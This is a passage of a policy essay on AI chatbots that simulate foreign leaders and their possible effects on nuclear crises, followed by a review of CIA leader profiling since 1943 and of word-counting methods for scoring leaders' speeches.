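Other sceptics doubt that a text-trained system can capture how people decide under strain. The CIA (2026) itself published an article in its journal in June arguing that AI cannot model intuitive and emotional reasoning as humans experience it. The article also declares that "AI cannot think", a much broader claim than the argument requires. Leaders seldom write down how fear or humiliation affects their judgment, and that is reason enough for doubt. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, who expects AI to "fail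 catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis because such a crisis would fall outside its training data. He was discussing early-warning systems, and current models handle unfamiliar problems much better than those of January 2025. But there is still no record of how any leader behaves in a nuclear war between nuclear powers. Human analysts lack that record too, as the Breaking Defense article notes, so Scharre's point counts against confident predictions by anyone.

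Wargame researchers also tend to claim less for these simulations than technology officials do. Svitlana Volkova, who builds them, doubts that language models are enough to model human behaviour. Wolfe, whose wargame at George Mason University used an AI adversary, says the system simulates a state's decision-making only "at a basic level".

### How reliance could change a crisis

Some scholars would worry even if the simulations were good, because their concern is with what governments do once they rely on machines. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists the main ways researchers think AI could upset relations between nuclear powers: miscalculation by machines, the loss of human firebreaks (points at which a person can halt an escalation), accidents, and the speed of AI-enabled warfare. Accidents and speed mostly concern weapons, but a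 chatbot that advises officials could also lead to miscalculation and the loss of firebreaks.

Even an accurate simulation could mislead officials when attacks are rare. Suppose that the other leader means to attack in 10 of 1,000 crises, and that a simulation is right nine times out of ten, whether or not the leader means to attack. It will predict 9 of the 10 attacks, but it will also predict 99 attacks that nobody intends, so only 9 of its 108 warnings, about 8 per cent, will be right. Now suppose that a government would lose 40 points by striking first, 100 by being struck first, and nothing by waiting if no attack comes. Striking first is the better choice only if the chance of attack exceeds 40 per cent. An official who knows the base rate, meaning how often attacks occur in comparable crises, will put the chance at about 8 per cent after a warning, and wait. An official who has heard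 only that the simulation is 90 per cent accurate may put it at 90 per cent, and strike.

Speed makes such an error harder to catch. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, several new technologies shorten the time for decisions and so raise the risk of misperception in a crisis. A simulated adversary replies in seconds, so an official who wants to wait another day to hear from the ambassador has a weaker case.

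In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2025) argues that an AI system may misread a signal even when it works as intended, and that this danger grows when nuclear powers mean different things by deterrence. Russian military thinkers use "strategic deterrence" for a continuous effort to influence an adversary, in peace and war, by military and other means. They accept more coercion and earlier escalation than most Western strategists do. A system built on Western assumptions could mistake a Russian warning for preparation to attack. A good simulation of Putin might prevent that error by reasoning from the Russian idea, so the strength of her argument against leader simulations depends on which idea of deterrence the builder uses.

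Johnson, in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, writes most directly about machines that simulate an adversary's intentions. He fears that officials who repeatedly see a catastrophe simulated will come to regard it as a normal possibility, and that software will attach a confident label to an ambiguous act. He also describes a feedback loop between two such systems. In his fictional Taiwan crisis, an American system estimates an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes, and American forces go on alert. The alert leads a Chinese system to estimate a 91 per cent chance of an American strike, so China mobilises its missile brigades, and the American estimate rises to 95 per cent. Both estimates may be accurate by the end, because each side's reactions created the danger.

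This is Schelling's reciprocal fear, with software supplying the estimates. Because Johnson made up the numbers, the story shows that the loop is conceivable but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Real officials might also notice that the other side was only responding to them.

Adversaries may also learn to exploit leader simulations. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, argues that even the most sophisticated systems are highly vulnerable to manipulation because the field has no mature way to avoid being "gamed". In a brief for *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a collection of policy advice from an Australian research project, University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks lists data poisoning among the ways AI could lead a government into a wrongful use of force. In data poisoning, another state corrupts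 the material a system learns from. A leader simulation is an easy target, since the person it imitates writes much of its source material. Deeks also thinks that adversaries may be slower to forgive a machine's error than a human one. If so, a government that blames a faulty simulation for its alert might not reassure anyone.

### Could better understanding make war less likely?

Other scholars also expect reliance on AI to change crises, but they are hopeful about the effect. In another brief in Erskine's collection, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could strengthen what they call security dilemma sensibility. Leaders show it when they are open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognise that their own actions may have caused that fear. Wheeler and Holmes think AI could help by finding patterns in historical and current data that analysts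 overlook, and they use the Cuban missile crisis as a thought experiment. A leader simulation seems well suited to their purpose, because an official could ask it which of his own government's actions look threatening. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that overreliance on AI would make diplomacy impersonal, since trust often grows out of meetings between people.

A second hopeful argument comes from deterrence theory. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers at the think tank's Futures Lab argue that restraint is harder to encourage when each side knows little about the other's capabilities and resolve, so algorithms that reduce this uncertainty should support deterrence. They criticize predictions of AI-driven instability for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames designed for other purposes. In their own experiment with 29 experienced players, they found no sign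 that a rival's level of AI changed how players first responded to a crisis. The sample was small, and the players did not consult a simulated leader. Still, the criticism is fair, and it applies to Johnson and to Zatsepina, who acknowledges that her analysis is conceptual.

Neither argument shows that better understanding always calms a crisis. If Khrushchev had used a simulation to predict correctly that Kennedy would give way over Berlin, he would have had a reason to push harder. Accurate knowledge can calm a spiral of the kind Jervis described, but it can also expose a bluff and invite a challenge. The effect also depends on whether both governments learn more or only the one with the better software.

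Wider debates about AI and nuclear deterrence are only partly relevant to leader simulations, because much of the case that AI is stabilising concerns warning and weapons. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's collection, suggests that AI could help states protect their retaliatory forces and improve the verification of arms control. However, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that AI, combined with widespread sensors and precise conventional missiles, could put mobile nuclear launchers at risk, which would weaken crisis stability. Zatsepina adds that competition over such systems is feeding an arms race. She grants that AI could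 stabilise deterrence in theory, but thinks this would need transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have.

A chatbot that imitates a president affects only beliefs about whether the other side will attack. It cannot find a missile launcher or protect a submarine, so the arguments about time and misreading apply to it, but those about weapons do not. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp revisited their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Horowitz thinks the effect on stability may change as governments gain experience with the technology.

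Most of these writers agree that people must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) puts meaningful human control first among its five principles. A leader simulation could satisfy that principle and still shape the decision, because a human official would give the order but his picture of the enemy would come from software. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) is about this kind of influence, where existing AI systems inform a state's choice of whether and when to fight.

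### Five disagreements that evidence could narrow

**Can anyone read a leader from afar?** ASPI accepts that assessing somebody without meeting him involves speculation, but thinks trained psychologists would do it better than officials do now. Advocates would have a stronger case if past human profiles predicted leaders' choices better than a simple rule, such as expecting them to behave as they did last time, because simulations would then have something worth imitating. Sceptics would have a stronger case if the profiles explained leaders well only after the event, or if successful profilers depended on private contact like Thompson's, which a model cannot get from speeches.

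Persona fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles a particular person. It can be tested by comparing a simulated Putin with a simulated, unnamed Russian president. If the simulated Putin's answers are no closer to the real Putin's, the sceptics are right that the model is simulating a generic statesman. Advocates need the named version to come closer, including on questions the leader has never discussed in public.

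**Forecasting accuracy.** The strongest evidence for advocates would be that analysts who used a simulation predicted leaders' decisions more accurately than equally skilled analysts who did not, with both groups recording their predictions in advance. The weaker claim that simulations provoke thought would require only that users considered the eventual outcome more often. If simulations improved forecasts in routine diplomacy but not in crises, that would support Scharre's concern about novelty. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, reports on language models playing nuclear-armed leaders, but the countries were fictional, so there were no real decisions to compare with the models' choices. Accurate forecasts would not answer Johnson's concern, because the loop Johnson describes can begin with an accurate machine.

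**How users treat the answers.** Even a poor simulation does little harm if the analyst doesn't put much trust in it. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, expects the result to vary with the leader, since flexible and doctrinaire thinkers will handle the same machine advice differently. Evidence that experienced users catch the machine's errors would support advocates of simulations, while evidence that users defer to it more under time pressure would support those who fear reliance. If users mostly ignored the tool, both its promised benefits and its dangers would be smaller.

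Leaders who learn that a rival is simulating them might carry on as before, in which case manipulation would be much less of a concern. They might instead plant misleading statements, or take alarming steps because they no longer trust the rival's software to interpret milder ones correctly. Evidence of either response would support Dover and Deeks. If leaders responded by making their fears and limits easier to read, Wheeler and Holmes would have reason for hope.

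## The record of human profiling since 1943

American intelligence officers had been profiling foreign leaders for eighty years before they could use chatbots to do it. At-a-distance profiling means assessing a person's character and beliefs from speeches, biography and reports, without an interview. These profiles are the best evidence on whether anyone can read a leader from afar, but the public ones are a biased sample. Most profiles are still secret, and the rest became known mainly because an agency was proud of them or somebody leaked them to win an argument.

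### Langer's study of Hitler

In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA, commissioned the psychoanalyst Walter Langer to study Adolf Hitler with three other specialists. In *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler*, Langer called his material "extremely scant and spotty". He had Hitler's speeches and writings, press accounts, and several informants who had known Hitler well. He filled the gaps with what he had learned from treating patients he thought similar, and admitted that this was not scientifically satisfactory.

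In Langer's profile of Hitler, the informants were more useful than the psychoanalytic theory. Almost every writer of the time attributed Hitler's confidence to his faith in astrologers, but people who had known him told Langer that this was absurd. The theory led Langer to interpret the huge pillars on Hitler's buildings as unconscious compensation for impotence, an interpretation nobody could check.

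Langer ended by listing eight ways Hitler's career might finish and describing how Hitler would behave as the defeats mounted. The main forecasts compare with events as follows.

| Subject | Langer's forecast in 1943 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | "The most plausible outcome", probably staged as a drama | Hitler shot himself in a Berlin bunker on 30 April 1945, out of public view |
| Military revolt | Unlikely | Officers tried to kill him and seize power in July 1944, and failed |
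| Flight abroad or capture | Very unlikely | Neither happened |
| Public appearances | Fewer and fewer | He seldom spoke in public in the last two years of the war |
| Place of retreat | Probably his mountain house near Berchtesgaden | He spent his last months in Berlin |

These are good forecasts for a year in which Hitler still held most of Europe. But Langer noted that Hitler had often threatened suicide, so anyone who took him at his word could have predicted it with little psychoanalysis. Langer also gave no probabilities. He called suicide the "most plausible" of eight outcomes, which could mean a 30 per cent chance or an 80 per cent chance, and he would deserve far more credit for the second. One of his supporting quotations, in which Hitler speaks of sacrificing himself for the people, came from Hermann Rauschning, a former Nazi politician whose reports of talks with Hitler many historians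 now distrust. The death was also not a spectacle, and German radio had to invent a heroic version.

Langer did worst on the most important subject, the extermination of the Jews. He wrote that their complete extermination in Germany and the occupied countries would follow if a Jewish assassin killed Hitler, but Hitler's government was already carrying it out in 1943.

The CIA museum page *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer* credits Langer with predicting that Hitler would kill himself just before the German surrender, but Langer's conclusion gives no date. That timing is closer to a separate report by his collaborator Henry Murray, *Analysis of the Personality of Adolph Hitler* (1943). Mother Jones quotes Murray as expecting that Hitler, if he chose suicide, would do it "at the last moment". The forecast also generalizes poorly to other leaders. Daniel Tsao, who runs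 the CIA centre responsible for psychological analysis, wrote in *In Memoriam* (2021) that whenever an autocrat is cornered, people ask whether he will "do a Hitler", and that history shows this to be rare.

### Jerrold Post's centre at the CIA

The CIA continued to profile leaders after the war. In 1961 it prepared a profile of Khrushchev for Kennedy before their Vienna meeting. According to Mother Jones, the profilers warned that Khrushchev could on occasion be "a gambler and a dissembler expert in calculated bluffing". A year later the agency's estimators wrongly judged that he would not risk putting missiles in Cuba. The profilers had identified the relevant trait, but their description gave no way to tell when he would act on it. In December 1961 the agency's psychiatric staff described Fidel Castro as so neurotic and unstable that he was quite vulnerable to certain kinds of psychological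 pressure. Castro held power for more than forty more years, despite an American embargo and repeated plots to kill him.

Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who joined the CIA in 1965, tried to make profiling more systematic. He founded the Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior and staffed it with psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, cultural anthropologists and other social scientists. According to Tsao, Post disliked "psychobabble" and wanted every profile to be "actionable", meaning that a reader would learn what behaviour to expect from the leader and how to approach them in a negotiation.

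In *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit*, Post (1979) explained how his staff compiled profiles. They regularly asked the State Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Council and senior intelligence officers which leaders interested them most. They read classified reporting and open sources, including biographies and press profiles, and asked officers abroad to fill the gaps. Post thought the richest material came from interviewing American officials and private citizens who had dealt with the leader in person. Official cables concentrated on current politics, so shrewd observations about a leader's attitudes and negotiating style often went unrecorded and could be lost when an administration left office.

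A language model can read every cable in the archive, but on Post's account its simulation lacks the best material, which is not written down until someone does the interviews.

His study of Menachem Begin gives more support to advocates of simulation. Few American officials knew Begin when he unexpectedly became Israel's prime minister in 1977, so Post's staff relied heavily on two autobiographical books. In one of them, Begin recalled arguing with his Soviet jailers about details of the Soviet legal code. From the content and style of his writing, the analysts identified his legalism and his inability to let an imprecise statement pass. They still considered these traits central to his character a year later, after the American ambassador and others had described him at first hand. This is the best public example of analysts assessing a leader mainly from text, but they learned how he argued,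 which is easier to get from a book than what he would concede.

The centre was slow to produce studies. President Jimmy Carter read its study of Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, on a Friday in April 1977 and asked for one on Shimon Peres, whom most people expected to be Israel's next prime minister, by Monday. The centre had nothing ready, and its analysts were still drafting when Begin won instead. An analyst with a language model could have given Carter something on Peres that weekend, though it might not have been any good.

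### Camp David, 1978

In September 1978 Carter brought Begin and Sadat to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, and after 13 days they agreed on the accords that led to the Egyptian-Israeli peace treaty of 1979. A month before the summit, Carter had told CIA analysts that he wanted to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin ...". He took three of the analysts' papers with him to Camp David.

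The paper on Begin described his growing rigidity and his habit of opposition. The one on Sadat, based on a study called "Sadat's Nobel Prize Complex", described a man increasingly preoccupied with his place in history, which a negotiator could use. Post's staff had noticed that Sadat said "I" far more often after his visit to Jerusalem in November 1977, and that he was keeping only those who shared his optimism close to him. The third paper compared how the two men thought. Sadat hated detail and saw himself as a grand strategist, while Begin wanted every word to be exact.

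Henry Kissinger, an earlier secretary of state, had often got past a deadlock over technicalities by appealing to Sadat's long-range goals, and Post's staff concluded that Sadat would make tactical concessions if somebody persuaded him that he would achieve his larger aims. The comparison paper recommended ways of handling Sadat and Begin together. At a CIA dinner that spring, one senior official had argued that the two should never be in the same room. At Camp David, Carter did largely keep them apart after a few days of angry meetings, and the Americans carried drafts between them. This fits the CIA's reading, but the angry meetings alone might have led him to separate them.

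Carter praised the profiles afterwards, saying, "After spending 13 days with the two principals, I wouldn't change a word." Tsao reports that Carter also wrote in Post's copy of his autobiography that Camp David would not have been possible without Post. Carter was well placed to judge whether the profiles were accurate, but much less able to judge whether the talks would have failed without them.

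Camp David also succeeded for other reasons. In the CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013), the agency historian Matthew Penney rates no factor above Carter's commitment to an agreement. Sadat had a failing economy and a dissatisfied army, and American analysts wrote in 1977 that his troubles at home gave him a reason to seek rapid progress. The 1973 war had given him the prestige to make peace, and no other Arab government was willing to make a deal. An analyst who knew all this but nothing about Sadat's vanity might still have expected him to sign. The paper on Begin, if anything, gave reason to expect failure, yet he agreed to give back the whole Sinai peninsula.

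Post claimed only that personality weighs heavily in unstructured negotiations between leaders from different cultures, not that the profiles produced the accords. Camp David was a negotiation of that kind. He thought it unnecessary to argue over whether personality or politics causes events, because most decisions have several causes. The Camp David papers were not a test of the kind of forecast Kennedy needed in October 1962, when he had to know what Khrushchev would accept and what he would do if he did not get it.

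### Saddam Hussein, 1990 to 2003

Post left the CIA in 1986 and became a professor at George Washington University. In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, he presented a profile of Saddam Hussein to the House Armed Services Committee. Post found no evidence that Saddam was psychotic, though people were calling him a madman. He described a ruthless man with a strong paranoid streak who used violence as a tool, had no wish to be a martyr, and did not want a war that would badly damage Iraq. Saddam would not "go down to the last flaming bunker if he has a way out", Post said, but would stop at nothing if backed into a corner.

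Saddam ignored a United Nations deadline to leave Kuwait, and in January 1991 a coalition led by the United States attacked and severely damaged Iraq. This seems to count against Post's profile, but Post had added "if he has a way out", and a defender can say that Saddam saw no way out that would have saved his standing. The profile would also have fitted a timely withdrawal, so an official could not have used it to predict whether a threat would move him. Post's warning about cornering Saddam was more useful. Retreating Iraqi troops did set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, although Saddam did not use his chemical weapons against the coalition.

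The lawyer Matthew Herrington (2003), in *The Limited But Real Power of Power Psychology*, reviewed a later version of the profile just after the second war with Iraq and gave it a "mixed verdict". He thought a reader of the profile would have expected Saddam to handle his last months in power much better, when he seemed sure that the Americans would not attack without the United Nations' approval. Herrington gave Post credit for predicting that Saddam would try to cause as much destruction as he could as he fell. American special forces secured oil fields and dams at the start of the war to stop him, so nobody knows whether he would have done it.

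In December 2003 American soldiers found Saddam hiding in a hole, and he surrendered. Post had been right that he cared more about survival than martyrdom, and anyone who expected him to kill himself as Hitler had would have been wrong. But Brookings' *Jerrold Post*, a tribute by a former colleague, goes too far in calling enemies such as Saddam "very predictable" to those who understood their culture and life.

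### Ho Chi Minh, Aristide and Putin's walk

The CIA has never released its 1950s profile of Ho Chi Minh, the Vietnamese communist leader. Mother Jones reports that a retired Marine who saw it told the journalist Thomas Omestad that it exaggerated Ho's Marxism and underestimated his nationalism. If he remembered correctly, the profilers missed something that others in the agency knew. According to the CIA's *Why CIA Analysts Were Doubtful About Vietnam*, the agency's analysts understood that nationalism was the basic motive of politically conscious Vietnamese and that Ho's movement had largely captured it. The case should carry little weight either way because it rests on one man's memory of the profile.

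The Aristide case is far better documented. Jean-Bertrand Aristide, a radical priest, won Haiti's presidency by a landslide in 1990, and army officers overthrew him in September 1991. On 20 October 1993, while the Clinton administration was trying to return him to office, CIA officer Brian Latell briefed senators on his psychology in a secure room. Within a day or so, according to The New York Review of Books, journalists were reporting that Aristide had visited a psychiatric hospital in Canada in 1980 and taken drugs for severe mood swings, and that Latell expected him to rule with violence. Senator Jesse Helms called Aristide a psychopath and said the CIA agreed.

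Many of the charges against Aristide rested at least partly on information from the officers who had overthrown him. These officers had shown American diplomats bottles of pills that they claimed to have found in his bedroom. Aristide denied that he had been in a psychiatric hospital, or in Canada at all that year, and Mother Jones reports that the hospital said he had never been a patient. The New York Times also revealed that the CIA had for years paid key members of the military regime for information.

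Parts of the profile were true. Haitians had known for years that Aristide suffered from depression, and many loved him more for it because he seemed to share their suffering. He had also openly called on soldiers to rebel. In *Selective Leaks of Classified Information on Haiti* (1993), Dennis DeConcini, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called some of the CIA's conclusions debatable but saw no evidence that anyone had fabricated or deliberately distorted information. He blamed the leakers for giving only one side. But honest analysts can still write a bad profile if they get their facts from the subject's enemies, and a simulated Aristide built from the same sources would have had the same bias. American troops restored Aristide in October 1994, and he handed over to an elected successor in February 1996, though opponents accused his supporters of violence then and later.

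Brenda Connors of the US Naval War College specialised in movement pattern analysis, a method that began with the dance instructor Rudolf Laban and infers how people make decisions from how they move. In 2008, after studying videos of Vladimir Putin, she wrote that he had a neurological abnormality and that Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism, affected all of his decisions. She conceded that her team could not prove this without scanning his brain, according to a USA Today report carried by WHAS11, a Kentucky television station. The Pentagon had paid outside experts at least $365,000 to work with her since 2009, and said that the research never reached the defence secretaries.

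Connors cited Stephen Porges, a psychiatry professor, as concluding that Putin was autistic. In The Moscow Times' *How the U.S. Struggles to Crack the Putin Code*, Porges said that he had watched the footage and would not diagnose any form of autism. Many people are uncomfortable in formal settings, he said, including most of his academic colleagues. Connors also gave practical advice, such as supplying Putin with "meaty policy research and white papers" and not expecting him to settle anything in public. This may have been good advice, but it did not depend on the diagnosis, and a diplomat who had met Putin a few times could have given it. Yekaterina Egorova, who wrote profiles for Soviet officials, gave similar advice without relying on neurology. She told The Moscow Times that she had advised the Soviet foreign minister to stand slightly behind the American secretary of state, James Baker,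 in photographs, to satisfy Baker's wish to lead.

### The invasion of Ukraine, 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is the best recent argument for profiling leaders. In RUSI's *Bringing the Leader Back In* (2025), the political psychologist Consuelo Thiers writes that the analysts who had thought an invasion unlikely focused on what Moscow stood to gain and lose, and gave little weight to Putin's own beliefs. When he invaded, some of them called him irrational. Profiles, some based on coded analysis of leaders' speeches, had shown him growing frustrated by 2008 and markedly more hostile to the West after 2014. Thiers thinks Western governments were too slow to change how they dealt with him.

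That is a fair criticism of the analysts, but it doesn't show that the profilers would have done better. One would expect Putin to grow more hostile before an invasion, but also during eight years of pressure that stopped short of one, which Ukraine faced from 2014. Thiers cites no profile that forecast the attack. The American government did forecast it, publicly and for weeks, using intelligence about Russian troops and plans. Putin's choice had changed from something nobody knew into a secret that spies could steal, a distinction Sherman Kent drew.

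Kenneth Dekleva, a psychiatrist who has profiled Putin and other leaders, offered a different explanation a few days into the war, in CBS News' *How experts compile psychological profiles of world leaders*. He still thought Putin was pragmatic and rational, but said Putin's intelligence chiefs had probably told him that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was weak and would flee or fold, and that the West would not respond strongly. If Dekleva is right, the analysts who thought an invasion would be a blunder were correct about the consequences but wrong to assume that Putin could foresee them. To predict him, they would have needed to know what his intelligence services were telling him. A simulation built from his speeches and essays would include his many grievances about Ukraine but not these briefings.

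Zelensky was even harder to profile. "Everyone got him wrong, including us," Dekleva said, recalling that the Americans had offered Zelensky a flight out. Profilers had plenty of material because he had been a television star before he was president, but nobody had seen him lead a country under attack. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA who was interviewing Dekleva, said he had never really understood the people he managed until they were under significant stress. Profilers and simulation builders face this problem in every crisis that is worse than the leader's last one.

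### Why the record is so hard to score

Dekleva, himself a profiler, acknowledges in *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* (2018) that some of Post's predictions were wrong, that the method had changed little since 2003, and that nobody had rigorously measured its outcomes. Most of the evidence of success comes from people who work in the field or are grateful to it. Post himself wrote the CIA's account of Camp David. Yevgeny Minchenko, a Russian consultant, told The Moscow Times that his predictions about Ukraine's president Petro Poroshenko had come true, but would not say who had paid for them. Successes also get more recognition than failures such as the Castro profile. Morell says that the most prestigious award for CIA analysts is named after Langer.

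Loose wording makes profiles harder to check. Post's staff once concluded that Bolivia's president, René Barrientos, would probably "burn himself out before his time". Shortly afterwards he flew his helicopter into a high-tension wire and died. Post told the story as a joke, but the prediction was vague enough that someone could count it as correct.

Many profiles also describe traits that nearly all leaders share. Herrington noticed that Hitler, Saddam and Bill Clinton, whom Post's book also covers, all turned out to have had lousy childhoods and come to think themselves rather special. Dekleva writes that "calling leaders narcissistic becomes a bit like calling bright persons smart." A trait common to most presidents does not help predict what any one of them will do, and a persona prompt built from such traits would produce the generic statesman that sceptics expect from a simulation.

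Culture is another source of error. Dekleva warns that psychologists developed many of their tests on white Western men, so the norms may not hold elsewhere. In 1979, Post explained his centre's attention to the Middle East partly by citing "the relative imperviousness of the Near Eastern mind to Western perceptions", a generalisation that is a poor starting point for understanding Sadat as an individual.

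The public cases suggest that profilers are fairly good at describing how a leader talks, what he wants and how to get on with him, especially when they can question people who know him. The cases offer much less evidence that profilers can predict what he will do next. A simpler method, which needs no psychiatrist, is to ask what steps he has taken before and whether he might take them again. *Profiling Leaders From Afar, To Anticipate the World's Next Moves* (2024), written for The Cipher Brief by a former CIA leadership analyst, includes this among the standard questions. To show that profiles add something to this method, someone would have to take a large set of old profiles, good and bad, pick out the forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong, and compare their accuracy with that of the simpler method. The CIA has the archive to do this, but it has not published such a comparison.

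### Diagnosis without an examination

Under the Goldwater Rule, the American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to give a professional opinion on the mental health of a public figure they have not examined. The rule is named after Barry Goldwater, the presidential candidate whom many psychiatrists pronounced unfit in a 1964 magazine poll without having met him. The association reaffirmed it in March 2017, after a flurry of publications about Donald Trump.

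The rule exists partly because such opinions are unreliable, as the Putin study showed, and partly because people use them to attack leaders they oppose, as Helms did. *The Perils of Putting National Leaders on the Couch*, by the psychiatrist Sally Satel, describes a book in which a psychoanalyst diagnosed President George W. Bush from afar and concluded that the "sole treatment option" was to remove him from office. During the Libyan uprising of 2011, *Covering Crazy*, in Columbia Journalism Review, criticized news outlets for quoting Post on Muammar Qaddafi's state of mind without explaining who Post was or how he reached his views.

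Practitioners reply that a profile written for a president preparing to negotiate differs from a diagnosis given on television, and Dekleva objects that the rule does not explicitly address who the profile is for. He fears that it will discourage younger psychiatrists from doing work that governments value, and would like the association to revise it to include training, peer review and the cautions that forensic psychiatrists observe in court work. He adds that most profilers now describe traits and avoid diagnoses, since most of the leaders they study are not mentally ill. Critics inside the CIA used to object that Post had never examined Saddam in person. Post's former colleague at Brookings answers that an intelligence officer's job is to work out what people they cannot interview are thinking.

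This is a good answer for confidential work, but Latell's briefing was also confidential, and it stayed so for only about a day. The rule also binds only psychiatrists who belong to the association. An engineer who types "paranoid" or "narcissistic" into a persona prompt is making much the same judgment about a person he has never met, and no professional body will ask him to justify it.

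## Measuring a leader's beliefs and traits from speeches

Some political scientists began counting words in leaders' speeches so that a profile would depend less on who produced it. Two psychiatrists may read the same speech and disagree about whether the speaker is suspicious, but a counting program gives the same score no matter who runs it. The score may still be wrong, but anyone can see how it was calculated, which was seldom true of the clinical profiles that Jerrold Post's staff wrote for the CIA.

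The older of the two main methods goes back to Nathan Leites, a Russian-born social scientist at RAND. American officials knew little about the Soviet leadership after the Second World War, and Leites tried to work out its rules of conduct from afar in *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951). An operational code is a leader's core beliefs about how politics works and how to succeed in it. The political scientist Alexander George thought the name was a misnomer because it suggests a rulebook. *Investigating Leaders* (Breuning 2022) recounts that George expected such beliefs to influence a leader's decisions without determining them.

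In 1969 George turned the idea into ten questions. Five "philosophical" questions concern the world: whether politics is mainly harmony or conflict, whether one can be optimistic, whether the future is predictable, how much control one has over events, and how much happens by chance. The other five, called "instrumental", concern method, such as how to choose goals, handle risk and time an action. Scholars answered all ten by reading whatever they could find by and about a leader. This took a long time, and the answers depended on which scholar did the reading.

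### Counting verbs

In 1998 Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young published the Verbs in Context System, a way to answer George's questions by computer. They assumed that leaders show how they see power when they talk about who does what to whom. A program called Profiler Plus finds the transitive verbs in a text and checks whether the subject of each is the speaker's side ("self") or somebody else ("other"). It then scores the verb as punish (-3), threaten (-2), oppose (-1), neutral (0), support (+1), promise (+2) or reward (+3). If a president says "The Americans threaten our ships, and we will support our friends", the program records -2 for other and +1 for self. *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1999) applies the scheme to speeches by George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton.

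The main indices are simple fractions. Suppose a leader's speeches mention 100 acts by others, 30 positive and 70 negative, and 60 acts by the leader or his country, 45 positive and 15 negative.

| Index | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness of the political world (P-1) | Positive share minus negative share of others' acts: 0.30 - 0.70 | -0.40 |
| Direction of the leader's own strategy (I-1) | Positive share minus negative share of his own acts: 0.75 - 0.25 | +0.50 |
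| Sense of control (P-4) | His own acts divided by all acts: 60 / (60 + 100) | 0.375 |

White's *Profiling the President* uses a scale on which -0.40 falls between "somewhat" and "definitely" hostile, and +0.50 is "definitely" cooperative. This leader describes himself as peaceable and surrounded by enemies. The frightened government in Jervis's spiral model would talk like this, but so would a government that planned to attack and wanted to blame its victim.

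Another index measures intensity by averaging the values of the verbs and dividing by three. If all 30 positive acts in the example are words of support and all 70 negative ones are words of opposition, the intensity score for others' acts is -0.13. If the 70 are invasions and other punishments, it is -0.60. Friendliness is -0.40 in both cases, so an analyst using only that index could not tell whether the leader was describing criticism or invasion.

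A raw score means little without knowing what other leaders score. Politicians like to talk about partnership and progress, so a score of zero, which looks neutral, may be unusually gloomy. Suppose the average leader scores +0.25 for friendliness, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.20. Then -0.40 is more than three standard deviations below the average, which is very rare. Similarly, if the average leader scores 0.20 for sense of control, then 0.375 is high, although it looks low on an index that runs from 0 to 1. White counts a trait score as high or low only if it is at least one standard deviation from the average of a comparison group, called a norming group. The choice of group matters because a president who looks combative compared with his predecessors may look ordinary compared with other world leaders.

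In a 2020 thesis, Luengas concluded that the method has trouble with populists. The thesis scored speeches by Donald Trump, Boris Johnson and Narendra Modi from before and after they took office. Trump and Johnson scored as far more cooperative than Luengas expected. Their scores moved in the expected direction once they were in power, but Modi's moved the opposite way. The conclusion rests on only three leaders, and Luengas's expectations may have been wrong rather than the scores.

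### Hermann's seven traits

The psychologist Margaret Hermann developed the other main method, Leadership Trait Analysis, in the 1970s. She was interested in personality more than in political beliefs. Her early software picked out key words with a few words on either side, and trained people then judged each one. Since the mid-1990s, the program Profiler Plus has done both steps. It scores seven traits, most of them as the percentage of relevant words that indicate a high level of the trait.

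| Trait | A high scorer | What the program counts |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual complexity | Sees shades of grey | Words like "possibility" against words like "absolutely" |
| Distrust of others | Suspects other people's motives | Nouns that suggest others mean harm |
| In-group bias | Is strongly attached to his own nation or group | References to the group as successful, strong or in need of defending |
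| Need for power | Wants to control people and situations | Verbs of attack, advice and influence, and concern with reputation |
| Belief in ability to control events | Thinks he can shape what happens | Verbs for actions that he or his group initiates |
| Self-confidence | Has a strong sense of his own importance | Uses of "I", "me" and "my" that present him as an authority or the source of an action |
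| Task focus | Cares more about finishing the job than about group harmony | Words about getting work done against words about people and relationships |

Hermann combined the traits into eight leadership styles, based on whether a leader challenges or respects constraints, is open or closed to information, and cares more about problems or relationships. White classifies Trump as "expansionistic" because he challenges constraints, ignores unwelcome information and concentrates on problems. But White had already chosen four of Trump's policies to explain, including the withdrawal from a Pacific trade agreement, so the study did not test whether the profile could predict them.

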